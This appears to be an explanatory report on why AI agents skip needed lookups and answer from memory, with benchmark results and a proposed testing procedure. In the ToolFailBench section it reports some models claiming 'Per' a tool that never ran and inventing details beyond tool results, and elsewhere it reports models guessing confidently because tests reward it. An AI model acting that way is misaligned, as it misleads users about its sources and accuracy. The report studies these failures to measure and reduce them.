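# Why AI agents answer from memory instead of consulting authoritative sources, and how tool design can correct it

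## The choice between answering from memory and looking it up

A large language model produces text using numerical weights, which its developers set by training it on a very large body of writing. An AI agent is such a model combined with software that acts on its output, for instance by searching the web or querying a database. An agent can answer a factual question from the model's memory or by looking up the answer. The model's memory, which researchers call parametric memory, is whatever the model can state from its weights alone. A lookup is a call to a tool that fetches information from outside the model.

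A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training cut-off, the date when developers stopped gathering its training text. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026), a study of when commercial models use web search, illustrates this with two questions. One is which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms, which any capable model can answer from its weights. The other is which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. That fact comes from a single day's market report, and a model trained earlier can at best make an informed guess. Questions about law often fall between the two, because the training text may include the statute many times over, but the legislature may have changed it since.

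### How an agent makes a lookup

The software around the model sends it the user's question and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model can then write either ordinary text, which the software passes to the user as the answer, or a tool call, which is a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a search phrase. The software, not the model, carries out the search or database query and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model then uses the question and the result to write either another call or the final answer.

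*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a set of 1,000 test tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, keeps the two steps of this loop strictly apart. In the first step, a setting lets the model either call a tool or answer. If it calls a tool, the software returns a prepared result, and in the second step the setting allows only text. A grader reading the record can then tell whether a wrong answer happened because the model never made the call or because it received the result and wrote something else. The call must also be well formed, because the software can't run text that merely resembles a call, so no result comes back. Soni left two models off the main ranking for this sort of output.

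The "choice" is simply whether the model's output contains a tool call, which does not by itself show that the model weighed what it knows. Pathirage and Srijomkwan borrow the term "metacognition" from psychology for this decision, but they interpret their scores only as measures of what triggers a search in particular products.

Some systems don't let the model choose whether to look something up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them. The simplest versions do this for every question, even when the model doesn't need the documents. An agent with a search tool is in much the same position once it has called the tool, but it might answer without calling it.

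### A worked example: the EU AI Act's starting dates

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. The Act sets many duties for systems it classes as high-risk, on matters such as data governance, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, or because it is part of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Suppose that on 7 October 2026 a compliance officer asks an agent, "When do the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply?"

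Until July 2026, the answer was that the high-risk duties would apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to regulated products (Annex I systems). An earlier copy of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives those dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed them by amending part of Article 113 of the Act, which sets the starting dates. It appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The European Commission has updated its timeline to match. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists the old date for regulated products next to the new one in its *EU AI Act Implementation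 Timeline* (2026).

An agent that gave the old dates from memory was therefore right on Sunday 26 July 2026 and wrong on Monday 27 July, although its weights had not changed.

A run without a lookup might go as follows. (This run and the next are hypothetical.) The software sends the model the question and a description of a search tool. The model, whose training ended early in 2026, immediately answers that the duties apply from 2 August 2026, with regulated products following a year later. The software finds no tool call, so it shows the answer to the compliance officer. Nothing in the record marks the dates as superseded. Since 2 August 2026 has already passed, the officer would conclude that the Annex III duties bind the firm today, more than a year before they do. A model whose training text included news of the Commission's proposal might add that a delay was under discussion, which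 would be a better answer but still wrong by October.

When the model looks the answer up, it first calls the search tool with a query such as "AI Act Article 113 high-risk date of application". The software runs the search and returns the text of the Commission's current timeline or, better, of the amending regulation. The model now has the question and the new dates in its input, and writes that the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If it read the regulation itself, it could add a qualification that the timeline leaves out. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

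The old date counts as a hallucination under the broad definition, which covers any statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the sources it should rest on. The model didn't invent the date, which was once correct, but it is no more useful to the compliance officer than an invented one. Definitions vary between studies, so a hallucination rate means little without the definition used to measure it.

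An authoritative source is the one entitled to settle the question. For the AI Act, this is the official legal text in force on the relevant date. The date matters as much as the publisher, because the version printed in the Official Journal in 2024 is official but gives the old answer. The Commission's timeline is convenient guidance from a body that helps to enforce the Act, but it isn't the law. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, likewise gives the new Annex III date correctly, so an agent that relied on it would get the date right, but the regulation would prevail if the two disagreed.

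### Four outcomes, and errors in both directions

Whether an agent should look something up and whether it does are separate matters, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The agent makes a lookup | The agent makes no lookup |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory is not reliable for this question** | Warranted lookup: a correct answer is possible if the later steps go well | Skipped lookup: the agent guesses or abstains |
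| **Memory is reliable for this question** | Needless lookup: extra time and money, and a chance of picking up a bad result | Direct answer: correct, quick and cheap |

The compliance officer's question belongs in the upper row for any model trained before July 2026. Had the officer asked when the AI Act entered into force, the lower row would be the likelier place, because that date has stood since 2024 and the amendment left it alone. The row depends on the model as well as on the question. A model trained in late 2026 may well have the new high-risk dates in its weights. (A lawyer might want a lookup even so, because an answer from memory comes with no document to check.)

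Reliability is also a matter of degree. Pathirage and Srijomkwan wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the training cut-offs of the five models they tested, so answering them should have required a search. Yet without a search tool, the models got 69% to 79% of the questions they chose to answer right, while blind guessing among the four substantive options would give 25%. The models could evidently answer some of the questions from background knowledge or by elimination.

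The agent has no label showing which row it is in, but it might have some measure of confidence. How useful that measure is depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a batch of answers at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. In principle, an agent could answer directly when its confidence is high and look things up when it is low. The AI Act case is a problem for this approach because a model's training text could strongly support the old date.

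Abstention, meaning declining to answer or saying that the information is not available, is harder to place in the table. An agent with no tools is right to abstain on a question about last week's news. If the agent has a search tool, abstaining leaves the user without an answer that a search might have found, so it counts as a skipped lookup. Pathirage and Srijomkwan score it that way, but they acknowledge the objection that this puts a model that seems to notice it lacks the information, and stops there, in the same category as one that ignores the problem. The second is worse for a compliance officer, because "I don't have current information on this" prompts a further check and a confident wrong date does not.

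Over-trusting recall, as the problem is often described, covers only part of one cell of the table, the skipped lookups in which the agent guesses. Some agents also call tools they don't need. In Soni's tests, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, released in 2024, called a tool on 78% of the 250 tasks that needed none. Qwen2.5-72B, a model of nearly the same size from another developer, had the same instructions on when to call a tool and did so on none of those tasks. Most of the 19 models in the ranking were close to Qwen, making needless calls on fewer than 2% of them. The Llama model also failed to make a valid call on about a quarter of the tasks that did need one, so an agent that calls tools readily can still miss the calls that matter.

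By contrast, Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on most of the news questions and on only 2 of 200 general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small made no needless searches, but it also rarely searched on the news questions, and often chose the "not enough information" option instead. Its instructions told it to search only for current information or obscure facts, which may have discouraged it from searching, though questions drawn from that week's news would seem to qualify.

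The two errors also have different consequences. Searching on everything is slow and expensive, and any search can replace a good answer with one from an irrelevant or mistaken page. Skipping a lookup avoids that expense but can produce a fluent, unsupported answer. With the AI Act question, an unnecessary search causes a short wait, while a skipped one could lead a firm to reorganise its compliance work around the wrong year.

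### What can go wrong after the call

An agent that looks up the answer to the AI Act question can still get it wrong, because it may reach the wrong source. DATUREX, a data-protection firm in Dresden, hosts a copy of Article 113 with the original dates. The copy is labelled with a text date of 12 July 2024 and a retrieval date of 18 June 2026, so a hurried reader could mistake it for a recent version. Official sites can also host outdated information. The Commission's own proposal for the amendment, on the website of the Council of the European Union, gives 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 as the dates for the high-risk provisions, because those dates were the law when the Commission wrote it. An agent that relies on that document will return the old answer. Including "August 2026" in the search can make this more likely, because it favours pages that contain the same phrase.

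A model can also retrieve the right text and not use it, which Soni calls result-ignoring. To expose this, the tasks that need a tool return a prepared result that contradicts the value a model would probably have memorised, so the final answer shows which one it followed. In the AI Act case, the search would return 2 December 2027 and the agent would still write 2 August 2026. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ignored the result on 30% of the tasks that needed a tool, and Grok-4.3, the best performer, on under 2%. The test treats the tool as always right, which is reasonable for measuring whether a model follows a result. But real tools sometimes return wrong results, and an agent that relied on a correct memory instead would fail this test while serving its user well. Soni treats fabrication as a separate failure, in which the model calls the tool and then adds invented details to what it returned.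 An example would be an answer that gives the correct new dates but makes up a fine for missing them.

Finally, the citation can be wrong even when the answer is right. Suppose the agent writes that the Annex III duties begin on 2 December 2027 and cites the Official Journal of 12 July 2024, where the AI Act first appeared. The date is right and the source is real, but the date in that source is 2 August 2026. The answer is misgrounded, meaning that the cited source does not support the claim. A check that only confirms that the cited document exists would miss the error.

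## Measuring how often agents skip a lookup they need

Before counting skipped lookups, an evaluator has to know which questions needed one. In ToolFailBench (2026), Soni has the tools return invented values that no model could know, so a model that answers without calling the tool can only be guessing. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) ask about news that appeared after the models' training ended. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) instead defines need by how poorly each model does unaided.

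### ToolFailBench

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks across five professions. Each profession has 150 tasks that need a tool and 50 controls that don't. The controls ask about concepts and definitions, which the model should explain directly. For every task, the model has nine tools suited to the profession. The legal tools, for example, cover case law, statutes, regulations, deadlines and jurisdiction. In an example from Soni's grading instructions, the tool's prepared result is a share price of $247.83, while training data would suggest about $180.

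Each response gets exactly one label. Four of the labels mark failures in the use of tools:

- Tool-Skip: the task needs a tool, and the record contains no valid call that the software ran.
- Result-Ignore: the model called the tool but did not use the result.
- Output-Fabrication: the model called the tool and added invented details.
- Unnecessary-Tool-Use: the model called a tool on a control task.

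Two language models and a rule-based program vote on the label. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was highest for Tool-Skip, at 0.78, presumably because a missing tool call is easier to see than an unfaithful answer.

Soni ranked 19 models, and the table shows seven of them. The first four columns of figures are percentages of the tasks that need a tool, and the last column is a percentage of the controls.

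| Model | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored result | Fabricated | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

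Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of clean tool use, at 86.33% of the tasks, but its lead over the next two models is within the margin of error. The median skip rate across all 19 models was 19%. Skipping was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which more often made the call and then ignored the result.

The models skipped these calls despite clear instructions. Soni prints the finance instructions in full as a representative example. They tell the model to call the relevant tool whenever the user asks for a specific value, add "Do not answer from memory", and warn that the model's training data is months or years out of date. An agent whose prompt merely mentions a search tool could well skip more often, though the benchmark doesn't test that.

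However, the Tool-Skip label covers refusals to answer and tool calls that the model wrote out as ordinary text, as well as answers from memory. The two judges also apply it when the model called a different tool from the expected one. The 11.8% for Grok-4.3 is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often it answered from memory. Soni doesn't break the label down further, so we can't tell how many skips ended in a confident wrong value.

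The two models that Soni left off the ranking, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, show why the log matters. In several cases their answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values, although no tool had run. A user would reasonably think that the model had consulted the source. (For mistral-7b the fault may lie partly with the software that reads the model's calls.)

Soni gives no separate skip rate for law and breaks down only the rate of ignored results by profession. That rate was measured with the fixed-rule program on the 17 models other than the two Llamas, and its median was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Since professions differ that much in ignored results, there is little reason to assume that the overall skip rate holds for legal questions.

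The two Llama models failed nearly all the controls because they made needless calls, and any call counts as a failure. Llama-3.1-70B got 8.9% of the controls right, against 98% for Qwen2.5-72B. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which introduces another benchmark for this decision, starts from the complaint that current agents call tools indiscriminately. Most of Soni's models did not. But Soni's finance instructions also list types of question to answer directly, such as "Explain X", and the controls fit those patterns. The low rates of needless calls show that most models can follow a clear rule on questions that are easy to recognise, but they are weaker evidence about agents that have no such rule.

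### Search decisions in commercial products

Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested five commercial models on 400 multiple-choice questions, once with each vendor's search tool and once without it. The questions cover technology, health, business and entertainment, with 200 on fresh news and 200 on general knowledge. Every question has a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer", so a model can always abstain.

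The authors sum up the search decisions in two scores, each running from −1 to 1. The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions:

Net Awareness Score = (aware − unaware) ÷ number of news questions

A response is "aware" if the model searched and answered correctly. It is "unaware" if the model did not search and then abstained, answered wrongly, or answered correctly for a reason that does not match the reference explanation. Anything else counts as zero, including a search that led to no correct answer, because the search engine may have been at fault. The Knowledge Integrity Score covers the general questions:

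Knowledge Integrity Score = (confident-correct − wasteful) ÷ number of general questions

Here a response is "confident-correct" if the model answered correctly without searching and for a matching reason, and "wasteful" if it searched or abstained. Another language model judges whether the reasons match.

GPT-5 mini searched and answered correctly on 77% of the news questions. On 3%, it didn't search and either abstained or answered incorrectly, which gives a first score of 0.77 − 0.03 = 0.74. The judge also rejected the reasons for some answers the model got right without searching, which lowers the score to 0.72.

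| | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4 Fast | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched on news questions | 91.5% | 90% | 20% |
| Did not search, answered correctly | 5.5% | 5.5% | 22% |
| Did not search, abstained | 2% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Did not search, answered wrongly | 1% | 1% | 10.5% |
| Net Awareness Score | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Knowledge Integrity Score | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Mistral Small skipped the search on 152 of its 191 valid news questions. It abstained on 90 of these, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong. So it skipped about 80% of the lookups counted as necessary, but gave the user a wrong answer without searching on only about 10% of the questions.

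The score depends heavily on how abstentions are counted. Leaving aside the judge of reasons, Mistral Small has 38 aware responses and 110 unaware ones, so its score is (38 − 110) ÷ 191 = −0.38. If abstentions counted as zero, the score would be (38 − 20) ÷ 191 = 0.09, and the model would look mildly competent. Mistral Small was right 38 times out of 39 when it did search, which supports counting abstentions against it. It might not have done so well on the questions where it didn't search, but the tool clearly worked.

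#### Sensitivity to time cues

Of the 200 news questions, 117 contained an explicit time cue, such as a year, "November" or "recent", but only one of the general questions did. A model could therefore score well partly by searching whenever a question contained a time cue, regardless of whether it could answer from memory.

After the main runs, Pathirage and Srijomkwan split the news questions by whether they had a cue. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the cued questions and 82% of the uncued ones. Grok 4 Fast searched on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%. GPT-5 mini's Net Awareness Score fell from 0.83 on cued questions to 0.58 on uncued ones, and Grok 4 Fast's fell from 0.85 to 0.57.

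This is a problem for legal work, where people often ask about the current law without saying so. "When do the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin to apply?" contains no year and no word like "current", so it would fall into the uncued group, although the answer changed in July 2026. However, the cued and uncued groups contained different questions, and the uncued ones may have looked easier to answer from background knowledge. Isolating the effect of wording would require asking the same question with and without the cue.

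#### Flaws in the comparison

Pathirage and Srijomkwan meant to give every model the same instruction as Mistral Small, to search only for current information and obscure facts, but found when they audited their code that GPT-5 mini never received it. Grok 4 Fast received it, along with a stray remark about extracting invoice data, and still searched on 90% of the news questions. The instruction alone therefore doesn't explain why Mistral Small searched so little.

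Detecting searches was a bigger problem. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the test software recorded a search whenever the product returned any response, so the data show a search on all 400 questions. Taken at face value, that would make Gemini the worst over-searcher in the study, which excludes it from comparisons. The software recorded 124 searches by Claude 3.5 Haiku on news questions, and the model abstained after 79 of them. In 31 of those 79, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, which suggests that the search results never reached the final answer. The study judges the other indicators plausible from a reading of the code, but the raw responses needed to check them were not kept.

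The test also has smaller faults: each question ran only once per condition, some questions refer to an unnamed "article", and some answers in the key are wrong. One puts a Sunday premiere on 18 November 2025, which was a Tuesday. The Knowledge Integrity Score also depends heavily on the judge's ratings of reasons, which nobody checked against human ratings. Without those ratings, the scores of the three products in the table rise to between 0.97 and 0.99. Differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast between Mistral Small and the two products that searched readily is too large for these faults to explain.

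### Developers' error rates with and without search

Most of the models in both studies are small versions or now have successors. For the newest models, the main public evidence is the system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model. System cards report how often a model makes factual errors, but not how often it skips a lookup it needs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's most capable broadly released model. OpenAI tested the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. These conversations were chosen to be hard, so error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use. The card's text doesn't compare results with and without search.

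The card does include a related test. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. This improvement helps users, who can more often see that an answer came without a search. But a tenfold difference could mean failure rates of 50% and 5%, or of 1% and 0.1%. The test also covers only cases where search is unavailable, and an agent that admits this may still skip searches it needs when the tool works.

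The latest available figures with search on and off are for GPT-5.2, the model described in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and some come from second-hand accounts. OpenAI had a language model with web access check answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, then reported the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post drawing on press coverage, gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and a lower rate with browsing. Aigazine reports errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of responses. According to Gend's *GPT-5.2 System Card Explained*, the claim-level rate with browsing stayed under 1% in five fields, including legal and regulatory questions.

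Aigazine's 0.8% fits Gend's account, so its figures probably come from runs with browsing. If the 10.9% is also a share of responses, search cut the rate of faulty responses roughly in half. This is a rough reconstruction from secondary sources.

The legal figure of under 1% sounds better than it is because it is a rate per claim. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* explains that most responses contain many claims, so the share of responses with an error is far higher. If a response makes seven claims and each independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5.5%. Typical legal prompts may also include few questions on which the law has recently changed, where memory is most likely to mislead.

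Figures from different reports are hard to compare, even for the same model. In its 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Thinking with browsing on had errors in 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses. Aigazine's figures for it in the later report are 1.1% and 7.3%. Different prompts or grading could explain the difference, so only comparisons within one report are safe.

By contrast, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview without web search or other tools on all three of its factual benchmarks, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card. The model answered 60.1% of one set of hard questions correctly, compared with 41% for Opus 4.6. Because these tests measure only memory, they help estimate which questions need a lookup, and those questions change as models improve. The tests can't show whether an agent would look up the answers.

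Even a well-controlled comparison of a model's accuracy with search on and off would not measure how often it skips a search it needs. With search on, the model can still make errors because it never searched, found a bad page or misread a good one. An evaluator needs a record of the search calls to tell these cases apart.

### Testing one's own agent

A designer can learn little about a particular agent from a published skip rate, because the rate depends on the prompt, the tools and how users word their questions. The following procedure measures the agent's own skip rate directly and avoids the main faults of the two studies.

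1. Write the questions in matched pairs. In each pair, one answer changed after the model's training cut-off and the other has stayed the same, while the subject and style are alike. For the AI Act, "When do the duties for Annex III systems begin to apply?" could go with "When did the Act enter into force?" Record the old answer, the new answer and the official text that contains the new one. An agent that replies "2 August 2026" has then used either its memory or an outdated page, and the log will show which.

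2. Write every question in two versions, one plain and one with a time cue such as "as of today". Because both members of the pair get the cue, the agent can't use it to work out which of them needs a lookup. Report the results for the two versions separately.

3. Ask the model all the questions several times with its tools switched off. If it already knows a changed answer, remove that pair. Do the same if it gets the stable answer wrong, since a lookup would then be warranted.

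4. Run the complete agent with the prompt, tools and settings that users will have. Log each call that the software executes, along with the input and the returned text. Take the log from the software that runs the tools and not from the model's answer, which may mention a tool that never ran. Before the test, check the log with a few runs in which a search certainly happens and a few with no search tool at all. The second check would have caught the fault in the Gemini data.

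5. Label every run and report each failure separately. On the changed questions, distinguish skips that ended in a wrong answer, in an abstention and in a lucky correct answer. Count failed calls, calls to the wrong source, ignored results and invented additions on their own. On the stable questions, count needless lookups, abstentions and wrong answers.

Soni divides ignored results by all 750 tasks, so a model that makes fewer calls has fewer chances to ignore a result. Dividing by only the tasks with a valid call better measures how well an agent uses what it finds. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result on 30.4% of all tasks, but it made a valid call on only about 79% of them, so its rate among tasks with a valid call is about 38%.

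#### How certain the rate is

Suppose the test has 200 changed questions, each asked once, and the agent skips the lookup on 24 of them. The observed skip rate is 12%, but another set of 200 questions would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, which Soni also uses, gives a range for the underlying rate. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

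[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.12 and n = 200, the middle of the interval is (0.12 + 0.0096) ÷ 1.0192 = 0.127. The part after the ± sign is 1.96 × 0.0235 ÷ 1.0192 = 0.045. The skip rate therefore lies between about 8% and 17%. Halving that range would take roughly four times as many questions.

Small tests can be falsely reassuring. If an agent skips none of 50 lookups, the confidence interval for its skip rate still extends to 7%. Asking each question ten times does not produce 500 independent observations, because an agent tends to repeat its decision on the same question. Repeated runs show how stable the decisions are, but the n in the formula should remain the number of questions.

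You can tell whether a change to the agent helped by running the same questions before and after it and comparing the results question by question. For example, skips might fall from 24 to 12 because the agent now looks up 15 answers that it used to skip and skips 3 that it used to look up. If the change had no effect, the 18 questions on which the agent switched should split about evenly between the two directions, and the chance of a split as uneven as 15 to 3 would be under 1%. This is evidence of a change even though the intervals for the two skip rates, 8% to 17% and 3% to 10%, overlap. The stable questions need the same comparison, because an agent that had started searching on everything would show the same drop in skips.

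## Why a model answers from memory when it could look up

Researchers have proposed four causes for skipped lookups: tests that reward guessing, poor calibration, a failure to look something up even when the model's internal state reflects the need, and the rewards used to train models to call tools. The evidence is uneven, and some of it explains needless lookups better than skipped ones.

### Tests that reward a guess

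In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech give a statistical reason why models make confident factual errors and an incentive-based reason why the errors persist. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026.

The statistical reason comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

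Inaccurate training text would make such errors more likely, but the researchers prove that they arise even without it. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. The judging test mixes true and false statements in equal numbers, and a statement counts as judged true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The two error rates are related as follows:

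rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − correction

The correction is small when false answers far outnumber true ones (a birthday has 364 wrong dates) and the model is well calibrated. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess whether a stated date is correct. It then misjudges about half of such statements, and the lower limit on its rate of false statements approaches 100%.

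A related result links a pretrained model's errors to facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely support this relationship. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which the text repeats many times.

A fee set in one obscure ministerial order is a fact of this kind, but the old dates in the EU AI Act are not, because they appeared in many documents and were right at the time. OpenAI's blog post on the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), defines hallucinations as confident answers that aren't true. That definition would include answers that became untrue after training, but the proof doesn't cover them.

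Later stages of training could remove many errors by teaching the model to admit when it doesn't know. But developers may have little incentive to teach this, because they choose and tune models by their test scores, and most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit, and it gave very little.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model can answer 60 of them reliably from memory, and on the other 40 its best guess is right a quarter of the time. A search would find the right answer to those 40 nine times in ten. With these invented numbers, the scores are:

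| What the model does with the 40 | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if only right answers count | Score if each error also costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Looks them up | 96 | 4 | 0 | 96 | 92 |

When a test counts only right answers, a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining, and a penalty for errors reverses this. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini because it attempted almost all of them, but its error rate was over three-quarters. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

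But looking the answers up scores best under both schemes, so accuracy-only scoring explains why a model guesses when it could abstain, but not why it guesses when it could search. Blaming the scoring for skipped lookups requires a further assumption. For example, developers may train and test models on many factual questions without a search tool, where guessing is the best option, and the habit may persist when a tool becomes available. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it. Their experiment changed the instructions given to already trained models, not the scoring used in training, so it can't show how much of the guessing comes from the scoring.

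### Confidence that runs ahead of accuracy

Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and an error loses L points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). If an error loses three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, and if an error loses nine, only when it is more than 90% sure. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls this target "behavioral calibration" in a talk of the same title.

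Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each question stated that abstaining would earn partial credit, which is equivalent to penalizing wrong answers. At the 75% and 90% confidence thresholds, all four models had negative scores and would have done better by abstaining on every question. At the 75% threshold, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, so a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. Each model had been told to answer only if it was more than 75% confident.

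The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 when the question didn't include the scoring and 0.18 when it did.

The researchers also tried a simple check by having models answer twice, compare their answers and abstain if they disagreed. The published averages imply that this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of the questions to 9%, and its right answers from 71% to 61%. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Disagreement between a model's answers is therefore a useful sign that it should look something up, even though the model tends to answer too readily.

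This sign may be absent for the AI Act question, because repeating a question only tests whether the model answers consistently, and a model trained before July 2026 could well give the old date both times. SimpleQA also asks for obscure facts, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president, so the degree of overconfidence may differ on everyday questions. All four models now have successors.

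### A need that the model doesn't act on

A well-calibrated model could still skip lookups it needs if its calibration did not influence its decision to search. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked for this problem in four small open-weight models. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, and a question counted as needing a tool for that model if any of the ten answers was wrong. The researchers then gave the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions designed around common misconceptions.

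The models' decisions failed to match their needs on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. These totals combine skipped calls with needless ones. The counts that Cheng and colleagues publish make it possible to separate them:

| Model | Arithmetic: skipped a needed call | Arithmetic: made a needless call | Facts: skipped a needed search | Facts: made a needless search |
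|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 45% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 15% | 60% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 14% | 57% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 31% | 74% | 17% |

The skip rates are percentages of the questions that needed a tool, and the needless-call rates are percentages of those that didn't.

On the factual questions, every model skipped more than half of the searches it needed. Each would still have had a lower total mismatch if it had never searched, because most of the questions didn't need a search. Qwen3-4B's mismatch, for example, would have been 31.3% instead of 41.8%. The models didn't consistently overuse or underuse tools. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on nearly half the problems it could solve alone, yet skipped most of the searches it needed. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often on problems it could solve alone (31%) than on those it couldn't (25%).

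The definition of need is strict: a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing the tool. Increasing the number of runs from five to 15 raises the average share of factual questions classified as needing a search from 22.5% to 31.4%. Meeting the definition also doesn't mean a search would have helped, since a web search on a common misconception may well return pages that repeat it.

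#### What the probes found

To see where the decisions went wrong, Cheng and colleagues examined the models' hidden states, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces for every word or piece of a word in a question. They trained one linear probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call the tool. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no depending on whether the total is above a threshold. If a probe predicts accurately on new questions, the hidden states contain the relevant information, whether or not the model uses it.

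The probe for calls worked well in most layers of nearly every model. The probe for need generally worked well on arithmetic, where a long expression is visibly harder than a short one. It worked less well on factual questions, whose difficulty is hard to judge from their wording.

The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. If need determined whether the model made a call, the directions for need and for making a call should be similar. They partly were in the middle layers of some models, but they were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the end of the question, where the model produces its next word. When Cheng and colleagues traced individual questions in two of the models, by far the most common error was that the model decided wrongly about the call even though the probe for need was right, a mismatch they named the knowing-doing gap.

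Another of their experiments helps to show how large the gap is. They overrode the model's decision, forcing a call when the probe predicted need and blocking it otherwise, so any remaining mismatch was the probe's own error. On questions kept out of the probe's training, the results were:

| Model and test | Mismatch with the model's own decision | Mismatch with the probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|
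| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, facts | 30.5% | 19.9% |
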